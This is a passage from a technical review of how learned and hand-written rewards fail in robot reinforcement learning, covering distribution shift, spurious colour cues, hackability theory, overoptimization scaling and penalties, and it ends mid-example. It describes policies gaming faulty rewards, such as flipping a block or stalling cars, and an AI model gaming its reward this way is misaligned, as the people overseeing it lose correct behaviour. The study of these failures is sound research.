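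The scratching task was harder to fix. Tien and colleagues gave its reward model more data, a larger network, perfect labels and every relevant measurement, and they removed the distractors, but the policy still could not scratch. Performance improved greatly only when they added an input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred. Whether a movement counts as a scratch depends on several measurements at once, including the previous point of contact, and the researchers suspect that the network instead learned simpler patterns that held throughout a trajectory. To add the new input, someone had to define a scratch by hand, which is part of the work that learning from comparisons was supposed to avoid.

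### Two attempts to keep the policy honest

Because the bad policies had moved away from the training data, Tien and colleagues tried penalizing that drift. They trained a second network to distinguish the behaviour in the comparison data from the behaviour that appeared during policy training. They used its output to estimate how far a policy had drifted, and subtracted a multiple of that estimate from the reward. They tried multipliers of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. None helped, and performance got worse, apparently because the second network's learned score also had errors, which the policy exploited. The researchers had fixed this network before policy training, so it could not adapt. They still think another form of the penalty might work.

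They also tried collecting fresh comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues had recommended. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded 10 trajectories from the current policy, compared them with the old ones and with each other, and briefly retrained both the reward model and the policy. The policy stayed poor even though test error stayed very low. This is surprising because a perfect judge would rank a spoon behind the head below a spoon at the mouth, and a few such comparisons ought to correct the sign. Perhaps the old data outweighed the new, or each round of retraining was too short. The paper calls the experiment preliminary, and it is weak evidence against fresh feedback in general.

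### Why low error on the data can mean a bad policy

Theorists measure the harm from a faulty reward as *regret*, the best achievable ground-truth return minus the trained policy's. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the ground-truth reward averaged a return of 128.9 and the one trained on the learned reward averaged −27.4, so the regret was at least about 156.

A small average error can produce a large regret because the policy determines which positions the robot visits. In the example above, the signed score is off by 4 points at positions 20 cm behind the mouth. If those positions make up 1% of the training data and the reward model is exactly right everywhere else, its average error over the data is only 0.04. A policy that keeps the spoon behind the head incurs the full error of 4 at every step.

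By the same arithmetic, if every kind of behaviour makes up at least a share p of the data, an average error of ε means the error on any one kind is at most ε/p. A sufficiently accurate reward model is then safe to optimize. But if some behaviour is rare, the model must be extremely accurate, and for behaviour missing from the data, p is zero and there is no guarantee.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that collecting more comparisons does not always solve the problem. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. With d features and n comparisons, the error in the fitted weights shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), but this measure of error leaves out errors that the comparisons cannot reveal. They construct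 a problem with four possible actions in which a policy that follows the fitted reward earns at least 0.1 less reward on average than the best policy, for any n greater than 1.

The feeding example shows how a perfect fit and a bad policy can go together. Let x be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, in tens of centimetres, and let the reward be

−a|x| − bx

The true weights are a = 1 and b = 0. While the spoon stays in front, |x| equals x, so comparisons can show only that a + b = 1. The weights a = 0 and b = 1 fit just as well, but a robot optimizing them moves the spoon behind the head.

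Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to be pessimistic and score each policy by the lowest return that any plausible set of weights would give it. If a and b can be any two numbers from 0 to 1 that add up to 1, a spoon at the mouth scores 0 whatever the weights are. A spoon 20 cm behind it scores between −2 and +2, so its pessimistic score is −2 and the robot stays at the mouth. In the four-action problem, this rule makes the shortfall shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The data must cover what the best policy does but not every possible mistake, which is a much more realistic requirement for a robot.

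The theorem shows that an accurate reward model can lead to a bad policy, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens. It also does not apply directly to neural networks, and Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be directly implementable for them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes practical substitutes, such as averaging several reward models or subtracting a penalty wherever the reward estimate is uncertain. The failed penalty in the feeding study had a similar purpose, and its failure suggests that these substitutes depend on an accurate estimate of what the data cover.

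A second theoretical problem arises when the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward exactly. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, build on work that traces overoptimization to distribution shift, including Fluri and colleagues' *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025). The reward model is fitted to give the best approximation for the starting policy's behaviour. As the policy changes, a different approximation would be better, so training may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's behaviour.

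The correction reuses the old comparisons but gives more weight to those that resemble the current policy's behaviour. If the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to produce the first item in a pair and twice as likely to produce the second, the pair gets six times the weight. This improved language models on summarization and chatbot tasks without any new human judgments. It would help the feeding robot less, because if the dataset never shows a spoon behind the head, it has no comparisons of that behaviour to reweight.

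### How much accuracy still tells a developer

Test accuracy is still useful. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models for a language model on data with different shares of flipped labels, and treated each in turn as the ground truth for the others. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.61 under reinforcement learning. But policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy could differ widely.

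Some reward errors also do no damage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified language model that learns by gradually making high-scoring outputs more likely. If the model rarely produces an output at the start, a wrong reward for that output has almost no effect over a limited period of training. An error can even help when a mediocre output is much more common than the best one, because training can get stuck on the mediocre output and scoring it too low lets the model move on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that training can be slow even with an accurate reward model if it gives nearly the same score to everything the starting policy does.

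These results are less reassuring for the feeding robot. Shang and colleagues' guarantee weakens quickly as training gets longer, and their setting has no movement from one state to the next. The feeding robot can move the spoon from the mouth to the back of the head in small steps, and under the signed score each step earns more than the last, so it can learn to go there even if it almost never does at first.

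### When no new recordings are possible

Developers sometimes have to train a reward model on a fixed set of recordings, which is called *offline* learning. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), Chen, Toyer and Shkurti built six small grid-world tasks to study what happens when those recordings contain a misleading pattern. They call the resulting failure *reward confusion*.

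In three of the tasks, an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stays there, still water predicts success, so a reward model may learn to reward still water. The agent can then earn reward by stopping anywhere. Chen and colleagues limited poor attempts to 10% of each dataset, reasoning that people avoid recording damaging failures on real systems. But a poor attempt, such as stopping in the wrong place, would show that still water is not the goal.

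Their method, IMPEC, tries to learn more from each human answer. It picks the recording whose rank would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty, then asks a person to compare it with recordings already in a ranked list until its place is clear. That place implies further comparisons without more questions, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A full list of 30 recordings with no ties yields 435 comparisons.

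With 300 answers for each method, IMPEC raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 on a task of crossing a row of lava, and from 12.9 to 18.1 on an empty grid. It made little difference on two tasks that involved finding a door or fetching a key. Each result comes from only five runs, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and ordinary preference learning failed six times, a difference that could be due to chance.

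Ordinary preference learning became as consistent as IMPEC when it had 1,500 comparisons. Chen and colleagues describe this as ten times the data, but they count only IMPEC's 150 initial pairs. It is five times the data if the answers used to build the ranking are included. More data worked here, unlike in the scratching task, presumably because these datasets contained some attempts that broke the misleading pattern. IMPEC may also be sensitive to mistaken answers, since one wrong answer can misplace a recording relative to many others. This is a serious concern for use with real people, because a few wrong labels did a lot of damage in Tien and colleagues' experiments.

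Later work on language models has tried changing the training data. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), a reward model was trained to pick the odd one out from five foods, four of which always came from the same category, such as fruit. It seems to have learned the rule "not fruit" instead, and on other categories it often did no better than chance. Adding unlabelled examples from the new categories was enough for it to learn the intended rule.

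*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) trains on ties, which are pairs that people consider equally good, and selects those that most reduce a model's reliance on spurious features. A tie could also correct the feeding robot's reward. Suppose a judge who cares only about distance rates a spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth and a spoon 10 cm behind it as equal. The correct score gives both −1, but the signed score gives them −1 and +1, which contradicts the tie. But someone would first have to record a spoon behind the patient's head.

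## A reward model that learned colour instead of size

The feeding robot's data had no recording of a spoon behind the patient's head, and data from a much simpler scene can have the same kind of gap. Suppose a person wants a robot arm to pick up a box big enough to store toys, and every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one. The person always prefers the clip with the large box. A reward model can fit all these choices by scoring redness, but it will then favour a small red box over a large blue one.

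Hwang and colleagues, who use this example, presented a method called ReCouPLe at the ICLR conference in 2026. The method takes a short reason with each choice, such as "the cube is larger", and trains the reward model to base the preference on that reason. They tested it on simulated tasks in which a robot arm must pick up, pull, push or place the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and always blue in the pushing and placing tasks. They swapped the colours for the test.

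### Why more comparisons cannot separate size from colour

Let size be 1 for the large cube and 0 for the small one, and let red be 1 for a red cube and 0 for a blue one. Suppose the reward for picking up a cube is

a·size + b·red

In every training comparison, the large red cube earns a + b and the small blue one earns 0. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that the person prefers the large red cube as

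P = exp(a + b) / (exp(a + b) + 1)

The two weights appear only as a sum. After n comparisons with the same answer, the likelihood of the data is P multiplied by itself n times, which still depends only on a + b. When the colours are swapped, the large blue cube earns a and the small red one earns b, so the prediction depends on a − b instead:

| a | b | Probability of preferring large red to small blue | Probability of preferring large blue to small red |
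|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

All four rows fit the training data equally well, whether it contains ten comparisons or ten thousand.

The model's final weights therefore depend on how it learns. In this example, gradient descent changes a and b by the same amount at each step, because they have the same effect on the prediction. A model that starts with both weights at zero ends with a = b and gives the swapped cubes equal scores. If the software instead records red as 3 rather than 1, each step moves b three times as far as a, and the model ends with b = 3a. The large blue cube then scores a and the small red one scores 3b = 9a, so the model picks the wrong cube.

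Colour probably has a similar advantage in images, since recolouring a cube changes all of its pixels while enlarging it mainly changes those around its edge. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that networks readily learn the features that vary most in the raw data, which are often shortcuts such as colour or background. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of image network on simple shapes whose colour, size, shape and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. When the cues later conflicted, all three followed colour almost every time. Training can even discard information about the unused cue. In one network studied in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), shape was harder to read from some layers after training than before.

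Pooling tasks with opposite colours may not teach the reward model to favour size, because the model also receives the instruction and can learn to favour red when picking and blue when placing. Pooling would help if the reward used the same a and b for both tasks. The picking data would then require a large a + b and the placing data would require a large a − b, which together favour size.

### How a reason enters the reward

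ReCouPLe represents trajectories and sentences as vectors of the same length. A pretrained language model called T5, which Hwang and colleagues keep fixed, turns the instruction into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. A trainable network turns each trajectory τ into a vector φ(τ), and the reward is

r(τ) = φ(τ)·θ

The method treats ψ as an axis and splits the trajectory's vector into a part parallel to it and a part at right angles to it:

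φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ, which add up to r.

The first loss applies the Bradley-Terry formula to r∥ alone, so the part of the reward tied to the reason has to predict the person's choice. A second loss discourages the rest of the reward from explaining that choice. If the person chose clip A over clip B, let d∥ be A's lead over B in r∥ and d⊥ its lead in r⊥. Hwang and colleagues tried two variants of the second loss:

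equality (ReCouPLe-EC): d⊥²

inequality (ReCouPLe-IC): −log[exp(d∥) / (exp(d∥) + exp(d⊥))], plus the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the whole reward

If d∥ = 2 and d⊥ = 1, the equality loss is 1 and keeps pushing d⊥ towards zero. The first term of the inequality loss is only 0.31, because the stated reason accounts for more of the preference than everything else combined. If instead d∥ = 0 and d⊥ = 2, the reward relies entirely on something the person did not mention, and the equality loss rises to 4 and the first term of the inequality loss to 2.13.

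The equality variant suits pairs that differ only in the way the person mentioned. In an earlier workshop paper, *Causally Robust Preference Learning with Reasons*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues note that their two cube clips followed the same sequence of actions and differed only in which cube the arm handled and where it started. The inequality variant suits pairs in which the better clip may have several merits and the person names one.

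A third loss applies when r∥ makes up more than a set share of the reward's total magnitude. It is meant to stop the whole reward from collapsing onto the reason's axis.

None of these losses specifies what "larger" looks like in a trajectory. If all the data came from the picking task, the trajectory network could place redness along the axis for "the cube is larger" and satisfy every loss, and a and b would be as hard to separate as before. The cube experiments avoid this because they also pair the same reason with tasks in which the larger cube is blue. As long as ψ relates to both instructions in a similar way, a trajectory's position along that axis has to be higher for a large red cube in one task and for a large blue cube in the other, and size is the simplest feature that fits both.

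By this argument, a meaningless code word attached to every cube comparison might work almost as well as the English reason. Hwang and colleagues did not test this, and all of their ReCouPLe results come from pooled tasks.

### Accuracy after the colour swap

In the main experiments, the reward model received each cube's colour, size and position, in shuffled order, along with the arm's state. Each task had 1,000 comparisons, and the clip in which the arm handled the larger cube was always labelled as the better one. A second version used camera images and 500 comparisons per task. The table shows how often the reward models correctly ranked clips of the picking task, averaged over three runs. The pooled models also trained on a second task, in which the larger cube was blue. This task was placing in the version with measurements and pushing in the version with images.

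| Training method | Measurements, original colours | Measurements, swapped | Images, original colours | Images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparisons, picking only | 98.0% | 54.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Plain comparisons, two tasks | 95.3% | 60.0% | 87.0% | 16.7% |
| Simple reason score, two tasks | 94.0% | 62.0% | 84.7% | 29.0% |
| ReCouPLe, equality, two tasks | 99.3% | 82.0% | 98.0% | 70.7% |
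| ReCouPLe, inequality, two tasks | 96.7% | 63.3% | 94.0% | 43.3% |

The simple reason score, which adds a Bradley-Terry loss on φ·ψ but doesn't constrain the rest of the trajectory's vector, did little for picking. The rise from 54% to 82% includes the effect of pooling two tasks, so the fairer starting point is 60%. On images, pooling made no difference to picking, and the gain from 17% to 71% is due to the reasons and how ReCouPLe uses them. The image model trained on picking alone scored 83.3% before the swap and 16.7% after it. These scores add up to 100%, as one would expect from a model that judged by colour alone, since swapping the colours would reverse each of its answers.

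Models trained on plain comparisons did much better on the other tasks when the input was measurements. Those trained on a single task scored 83% on placing, 87% on pulling and 99% on pushing after the swap. The comparisons cannot show whether size or colour matters, but a network may still favour size, perhaps here because the arm moves slightly differently around a larger cube.

With all four tasks pooled and measurements as input, the advantage nearly disappeared. The equality variant averaged 87.8% after the swap and plain comparisons averaged 86.4%. On pulling, ReCouPLe lost: the equality variant scored 86.0%, against 91.3% for the simple reason score and 90.7% for plain comparisons. The case for the method is much stronger on images, where the four-task averages were 98.5% for the equality variant and 70.5% for plain comparisons. (The paper's discussion at one point calls colour the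 causal feature and size the distractor, which is a slip. The labels follow size throughout.)

Most of the benefit seems to come from the loss on the orthogonal part. Without it, average accuracy on the two swapped tasks fell from 87.2% to 72.6%, about the level of plain comparisons. Removing the limit on r∥ as well made almost no further difference. The workshop paper describes the method as robust to the weight on that limit, but in its image results for the inequality variant, raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 increased accuracy on pushing from 65.3% to 92.7% and reduced accuracy on picking from 56.0% to 43.3%.

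Hwang and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons per task in the two-task experiment with measurements. These are the results for picking with swapped colours:

| Comparisons per task | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparisons | 57.3% | 62.7% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| Simple reason score | 54.0% | 61.3% | 62.0% | 76.0% |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 73.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 91.3% |

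ReCouPLe did better with 200 comparisons per task than plain comparisons did with 2,000. Plain comparisons still improved by 12 points, which would be impossible under the calculation above if picking were the only task. The placing data, with its opposite colours, presumably caused the improvement.

People would not have to explain every choice. When only 25% of the pairs came with a reason, the equality variant's picking accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 82.0% when every pair had one. Placing accuracy was 94.0% in both cases. With reasons on 50% of pairs, picking accuracy was lower still, at 76.7%, so differences of a few points are probably noise. Replacing the single reason with 16 paraphrases, including "smaller cube is not picked", raised picking accuracy to 86.7%.

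A harder test used background colour as the spurious feature and included varied reasons for the preferences. When the task was to push a puck to a goal, the preferred clips had a blue background and the rejected clips a grey one. In a version with a wall, the colours were reversed. With the backgrounds swapped, models trained on one task with plain comparisons scored 23% and 11%. The inequality variant scored 79% and 90%, compared with 71% and 76% for the equality variant, as its design would suggest for clips that differ in several ways.

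### From the reward to the policy

To test whether the rewards were useful for training, Hwang and colleagues used each reward model to score a fixed set of recordings of mixed quality, then trained policies offline on the scored recordings. In the cube tasks with swapped colours, policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards succeeded more often than those trained on the pooled alternatives, most clearly in picking and pulling. The pulling result is odd because ReCouPLe's four-task reward model was less accurate than its rivals on that task.

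They also tested the reward model on a task left out of its training, picking and placing without a wall. They had trained it on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and carrying it past a wall, with 2,000 comparisons for each task. Accuracy on the new task was 66.3% for the equality variant and 62.7% for the inequality variant, compared with 54.7% for plain comparisons and 55.3% for the simple reason score. The paper reports up to twice the policy performance of the baselines on new tasks, though even the equality variant misranked about a third of pairs.

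In these puck tasks, reward accuracy under changed conditions correlated closely with policy success (0.92), and Hwang and colleagues propose using this accuracy to detect whether a reward model has separated causes from spurious features. For the cubes, this check requires a test set with swapped colours. A developer who knew that colour was the problem could add some of those clips to the training data. The check is therefore most needed when the developer hasn't identified the spurious feature, but that is also when it is hardest to build the test set.

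### Feature preferences and comparative corrections

An earlier method creates the missing comparisons by editing the old ones. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) described mushrooms by six features, such as colour, shape and smell. They asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred, which they preferred on each feature, and which features had mattered to the choice. If a person mentions only some features, the method assumes the others were irrelevant to the choice. It then copies the comparison, swaps the irrelevant values, and keeps the same answer.

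If a person prefers the large red cube to the small blue one "because it is larger", that reason supplies a second comparison, in which a large blue cube beats a small red one. The reward difference is a + b in the original comparison and a − b in the second, where a is the reward for being large rather than small and b is the reward for being red rather than blue. For any a, the total Bradley-Terry penalty is lowest at b = 0. With a = 4, it is 0.04 if b = 0 and 0.13 if b = 2. Asking directly about size also helps, because the answer depends only on a.

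In simulations, this combination needed fewer comparisons than plain preferences to learn accurate rewards, especially when only one of the six features mattered. It also worked on a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 identified the relevant features from descriptions people had written for an earlier study. Peng and colleagues also recruited 36 people, 12 for each type of question. Describing what mattered did not take significantly longer than only choosing, but comparing every feature without a description did. With 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The participants also followed a scoring rule the researchers gave them, so the study did not test whether people can correctly report the reasons for their own preferences.

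The method needs a list of features that software can change one at a time, and Peng and colleagues tested it only with linear rewards on single choices, without any movement over time. Exchanging the cubes' colours would have been easy in the cube measurements, because colour is one of the inputs, but in robot video it would mean editing the images. Hwang and colleagues based their simple reason score on this method but left out the exchange, so the score's weak results are not evidence against the exchange.

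The comparative corrections of Yang and colleagues, such as "move farther from the stove", can also separate the two weights. Suppose the arm picks up a small blue cube and the person says "pick a larger one". In the imaginary trajectory, the arm picks up a larger cube of the same colour. Preferring this trajectory to the original depends on a. Preferring it to the result of a correction the person did not give, such as "pick a redder one", depends on a − b.

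For this to work, the vector for "larger" must not include redness. In the encoders' training data, each sentence describes how trajectory B differs from trajectory A, whether or not anyone would want that difference. If φ_A and φ_B are the trajectories' vectors and ψ is the sentence's, the loss is

−log[1 / (1 + exp(−ψ·(φ_B − φ_A)))]

which is small when the sentence's vector points from A towards B. If every larger cube in these pairs were also redder, "larger" could come to mean both. The need for varied data would then have moved from the comparisons to the earlier round of training. In a simulated cube-lifting task, the trained encoders matched 85% of held-out sentences to the correct direction of change. With T5 kept fixed, as it is in ReCouPLe, the figure was 76%.

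Yang and colleagues tested their method with ten people and a real robot arm, which had to take a spoon from a hook on the wall without passing over a pan on a stove. Each person gave 20 language corrections and 20 ordinary comparisons, and rated the system's best trajectory after every five. Nine people found language time-efficient and eight found it adaptable, compared with one and three for comparisons. However, eight found comparisons convenient, compared with six for language. Average ratings under language feedback dipped between the fifth and tenth corrections, which the researchers suggest may be due to the small number of participants.

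In this study, the system chose its best trajectory from existing recordings, which is a less demanding test than training a new policy against the learned reward.

### When the stated reason is wrong

Hwang and colleagues tested ReCouPLe only in simulation, and software supplied both the choices and the reasons. In the cube tasks, the reason was always about size and always correct. In the puck tasks, the software drew a reason at random, favouring the parts of the known reward on which the preferred clip had the biggest lead. It can occasionally pick a part on which the preferred clip was slightly worse, but they did not measure the effect of such reasons. They acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect, and suggest asking for one only when it would be most informative.

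People can be confidently wrong about why they chose something. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes a classic experiment in which people preferred the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people explained their choice by differences they thought they had noticed. In Wu's own experiment, 50 people repeatedly chose between two chatbot answers and then justified their choices. In 200 trials, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They failed to notice in 91% of these trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. Cube sizes are easier to judge than unfamiliar text, so the error rate for robot clips may well be lower, especially when nobody deliberately switches them.

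*Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) found that irrelevant reasons hampered preference learning in language models, and that detailed reasons were less efficient than general ones. ReCouPLe could be more vulnerable to bad reasons, because its losses require the stated reason to explain the choice. If a person chose the larger cube but said "because it is red", the first loss would tie the preference to redness and the second would suppress any reward for size outside the redness axis. Plain comparisons don't settle the balance between a and b, but making this mistake consistently would push it towards colour.

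## Hand-written rewards and their repair with human comparisons

An engineer can write the reward as a formula without relying on anyone's choices or stated reasons, but the formula can still differ from what the engineer wanted. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) cites the example of a block-stacking robot whose reward depended on the height of the block's bottom face. The robot learned to flip the block over, which raises that face without stacking anything.

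Most general research on reward hacking has used games, simulators and language models. Its results need some adapting for robots, because robot trials are slow, mistakes can break things, and rewards often depend on camera images.

### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

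J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

J is a policy's average return, so switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, because the omitted room is never worth more than a rewarded one.

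Allowing random policies removes this protection. A policy that always cleans the bedroom and kitchen earns 1 under the proxy reward and 2 under the true reward. A policy that always cleans the attic, and cleans the bedroom half the time, earns 1.5 under both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

The main theorem generalizes this to all randomized policies. Among them, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each situation and action, weighted by how often the policy visits them. Each policy is a point in a space of visit frequencies, and each reward is a direction in that space. If the two directions differ, a small step from almost any point can raise one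 return and lower the other. Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help, because they still leave room for such a step. A finite list of policies may not leave room for one, and Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for such a list.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, which a physical arm does not have. But a robot's policy is usually a network with continuously adjustable parameters and some randomness in its actions, so it is closer to the unrestricted case than to the finite list. Rewards computed from images give the same score to any two situations that look the same, such as the real and false grasps of 2017, so they cannot rank every policy as the true reward does.

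A hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked, however, because the definition counts a pair of policies even if training would never find them or the disagreement is tiny. Skalse and colleagues describe the definition as arguably too strict. They advise using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deploying it.

### More capable agents and longer optimization

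Experiments can measure how often training finds a harmful policy. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulators, which covered highway traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid, and varied the size of the policy network. In five of the nine cases, larger networks ended up with lower true reward, and in four of those five, the behaviour changed abruptly once the network reached a certain size.

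In one traffic task, the policy controlled cars joining a highway. The true reward depended on average commute time, but the proxy was average speed. Smaller policy networks merged the cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped them on the ramp. Stopping them raised the average speed, because more cars were on the highway than waiting, but it made the average commute much longer.

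More capable agents do not always do worse under a proxy reward. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and earned higher game scores, although some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

Pan and colleagues also varied factors other than network size. True reward fell with longer training in Riverraid, with finer control of the cars' acceleration, and slightly with more infection testing, which gave the pandemic policy better information. Robots improve in similar ways, through more precise motors and better cameras, so a reward formula that worked on an old arm may need checking again on a new one. An abrupt change is also harder to tolerate on a physical robot, where the first bad trial can do damage. Pan and colleagues proposed detecting such changes by comparing a new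 policy with a trusted one, which a robot developer could do in simulation first.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of overoptimization for learned rewards in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They worked with language models and replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the true, or "gold", reward. They had this model label 100,000 comparisons and used most of them to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

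The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which expresses how far a policy's distribution of outputs has moved from where it started. With d as the square root of that divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

choosing the best of n outputs: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

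The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n selection peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls to zero when d = 5.

The true reward falls when the proxy's errors are systematically larger in the places optimization reaches, as with the feeding robot's bonus for positions behind the head. Ordinary noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the true reward has three times the variance of the noise. On average, three quarters of any gain in proxy score is then real, so the proxy overstates the improvement but the true reward does not decline.

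More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models were barely better than chance. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with far fewer, so that threshold does not transfer to robots. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the number of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in language models trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and the reinforcement learning formula fits them too.

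In the language experiments, a larger policy gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more, which seems to conflict with the traffic experiments. This may be because both language models were already competent at the start, whereas a larger traffic network could learn a strategy that a smaller one never learned.

The obvious use of the curve is to stop training near its peak. On a robot, finding that peak requires real trials. A few dozen per saved policy, as in Liu and colleagues' cube-pushing tests, would locate it only roughly. Gao and colleagues could select the best of as many as 60,000 outputs, but making that many attempts on a physical arm is infeasible.

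### Staying close to a trusted policy

Language-model developers usually limit overoptimization with a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue for a different penalty, which follows from their definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, the optimized policy must do worse than a base policy, and the proxy must have been reasonable to begin with. The second condition excludes rewards such as the negative of the true reward, which would produce terrible behaviour if optimized but which nobody would call a proxy. They therefore require a positive correlation, r, between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions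 that the base policy visits. Average speed qualifies in the traffic task because faster traffic goes with shorter commutes in ordinary driving.

A guarantee follows from this correlation. Rescale both rewards so that, on the base policy's behaviour, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy P then equals

P = rT + √(1 − r²)·E

where T is the true reward and E is an error that is uncorrelated with T and averages zero. A new policy may visit states where E is high, but it can raise the average of E by at most √χ². The quantity χ², or chi-squared divergence, measures how differently the two policies divide their time among states and actions. Rearranging gives

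true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²)·√χ²) / r

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least 0.375. If the policy has moved further and χ² = 4, the bound drops to −0.375, so the same proxy gain no longer guarantees improvement. The penalty keeps χ² small, and it can be weaker when the proxy is better.

The usual KL penalty compares the actions two policies would choose in the same situation, while the proposed penalty compares where they end up. This matters more for a robot because small differences in movement add up. If an arm moves a spoon 1 mm further at each step than it would under the base policy, its actions hardly change, but after 200 steps the spoon is 20 cm from where the base policy would have put it. Chi-squared also grows faster than KL when the new policy spends more time in places the base policy rarely visits. If the base policy has the spoon behind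 the patient's head in 1% of its steps and a new policy always keeps it there, χ² is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99, while the KL divergence between the same visit frequencies is about 4.6.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests on traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a language model, penalizing differences in visited states gave higher true reward than penalizing differences in actions. Results also depended less on the penalty's strength with chi-squared divergence than with KL divergence. None of the four tasks involves a robot, and a similar penalty did not help when Tien and colleagues tried it. This may be because they did not keep training the network that distinguishes new behaviour from old. Laidlaw and colleagues based their penalty on GAIL, an imitation-learning method that does keep training this network. A network that compares camera images could also react to lighting changes unrelated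 to the robot's behaviour.

The penalty can also discourage improvement, since a much better policy may have to behave very differently from the base policy. Opryshko and colleagues looked for penalty strengths at which a policy trained on the true reward would rank above both the safe starting policy and a hacking policy. With one common way of randomizing the policies' actions, no strength worked in any of ten runs in three of their four small grid worlds. With another, a suitable strength existed in some runs, but in one world no run had one. When the base policy is poor, the remaining option is to change the reward.

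### Correcting the formula with comparisons

Engineers already do this by hand: they train a policy, watch what goes wrong and edit the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate the editing with a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It keeps the engineer's formula and adds a learned correction g:

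repaired reward = hand-written reward + g

The correction g starts at zero. In each round, the system trains a policy on the repaired reward and records trajectories from it and from a *reference policy*, which can be an older controller or a policy trained to imitate a few demonstrations. A judge compares one policy's trajectories with the other's, and the system refits g to all the comparisons so far. The method pairs trajectories this way because a policy that exploits the formula will usually look bad beside an ordinary one, even a mediocre one.

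A comparison that contradicts the formula leaves two ways to fix it. In this invented example, a robot has to clear a table, and the formula rewards it for how much it removes and how fast:

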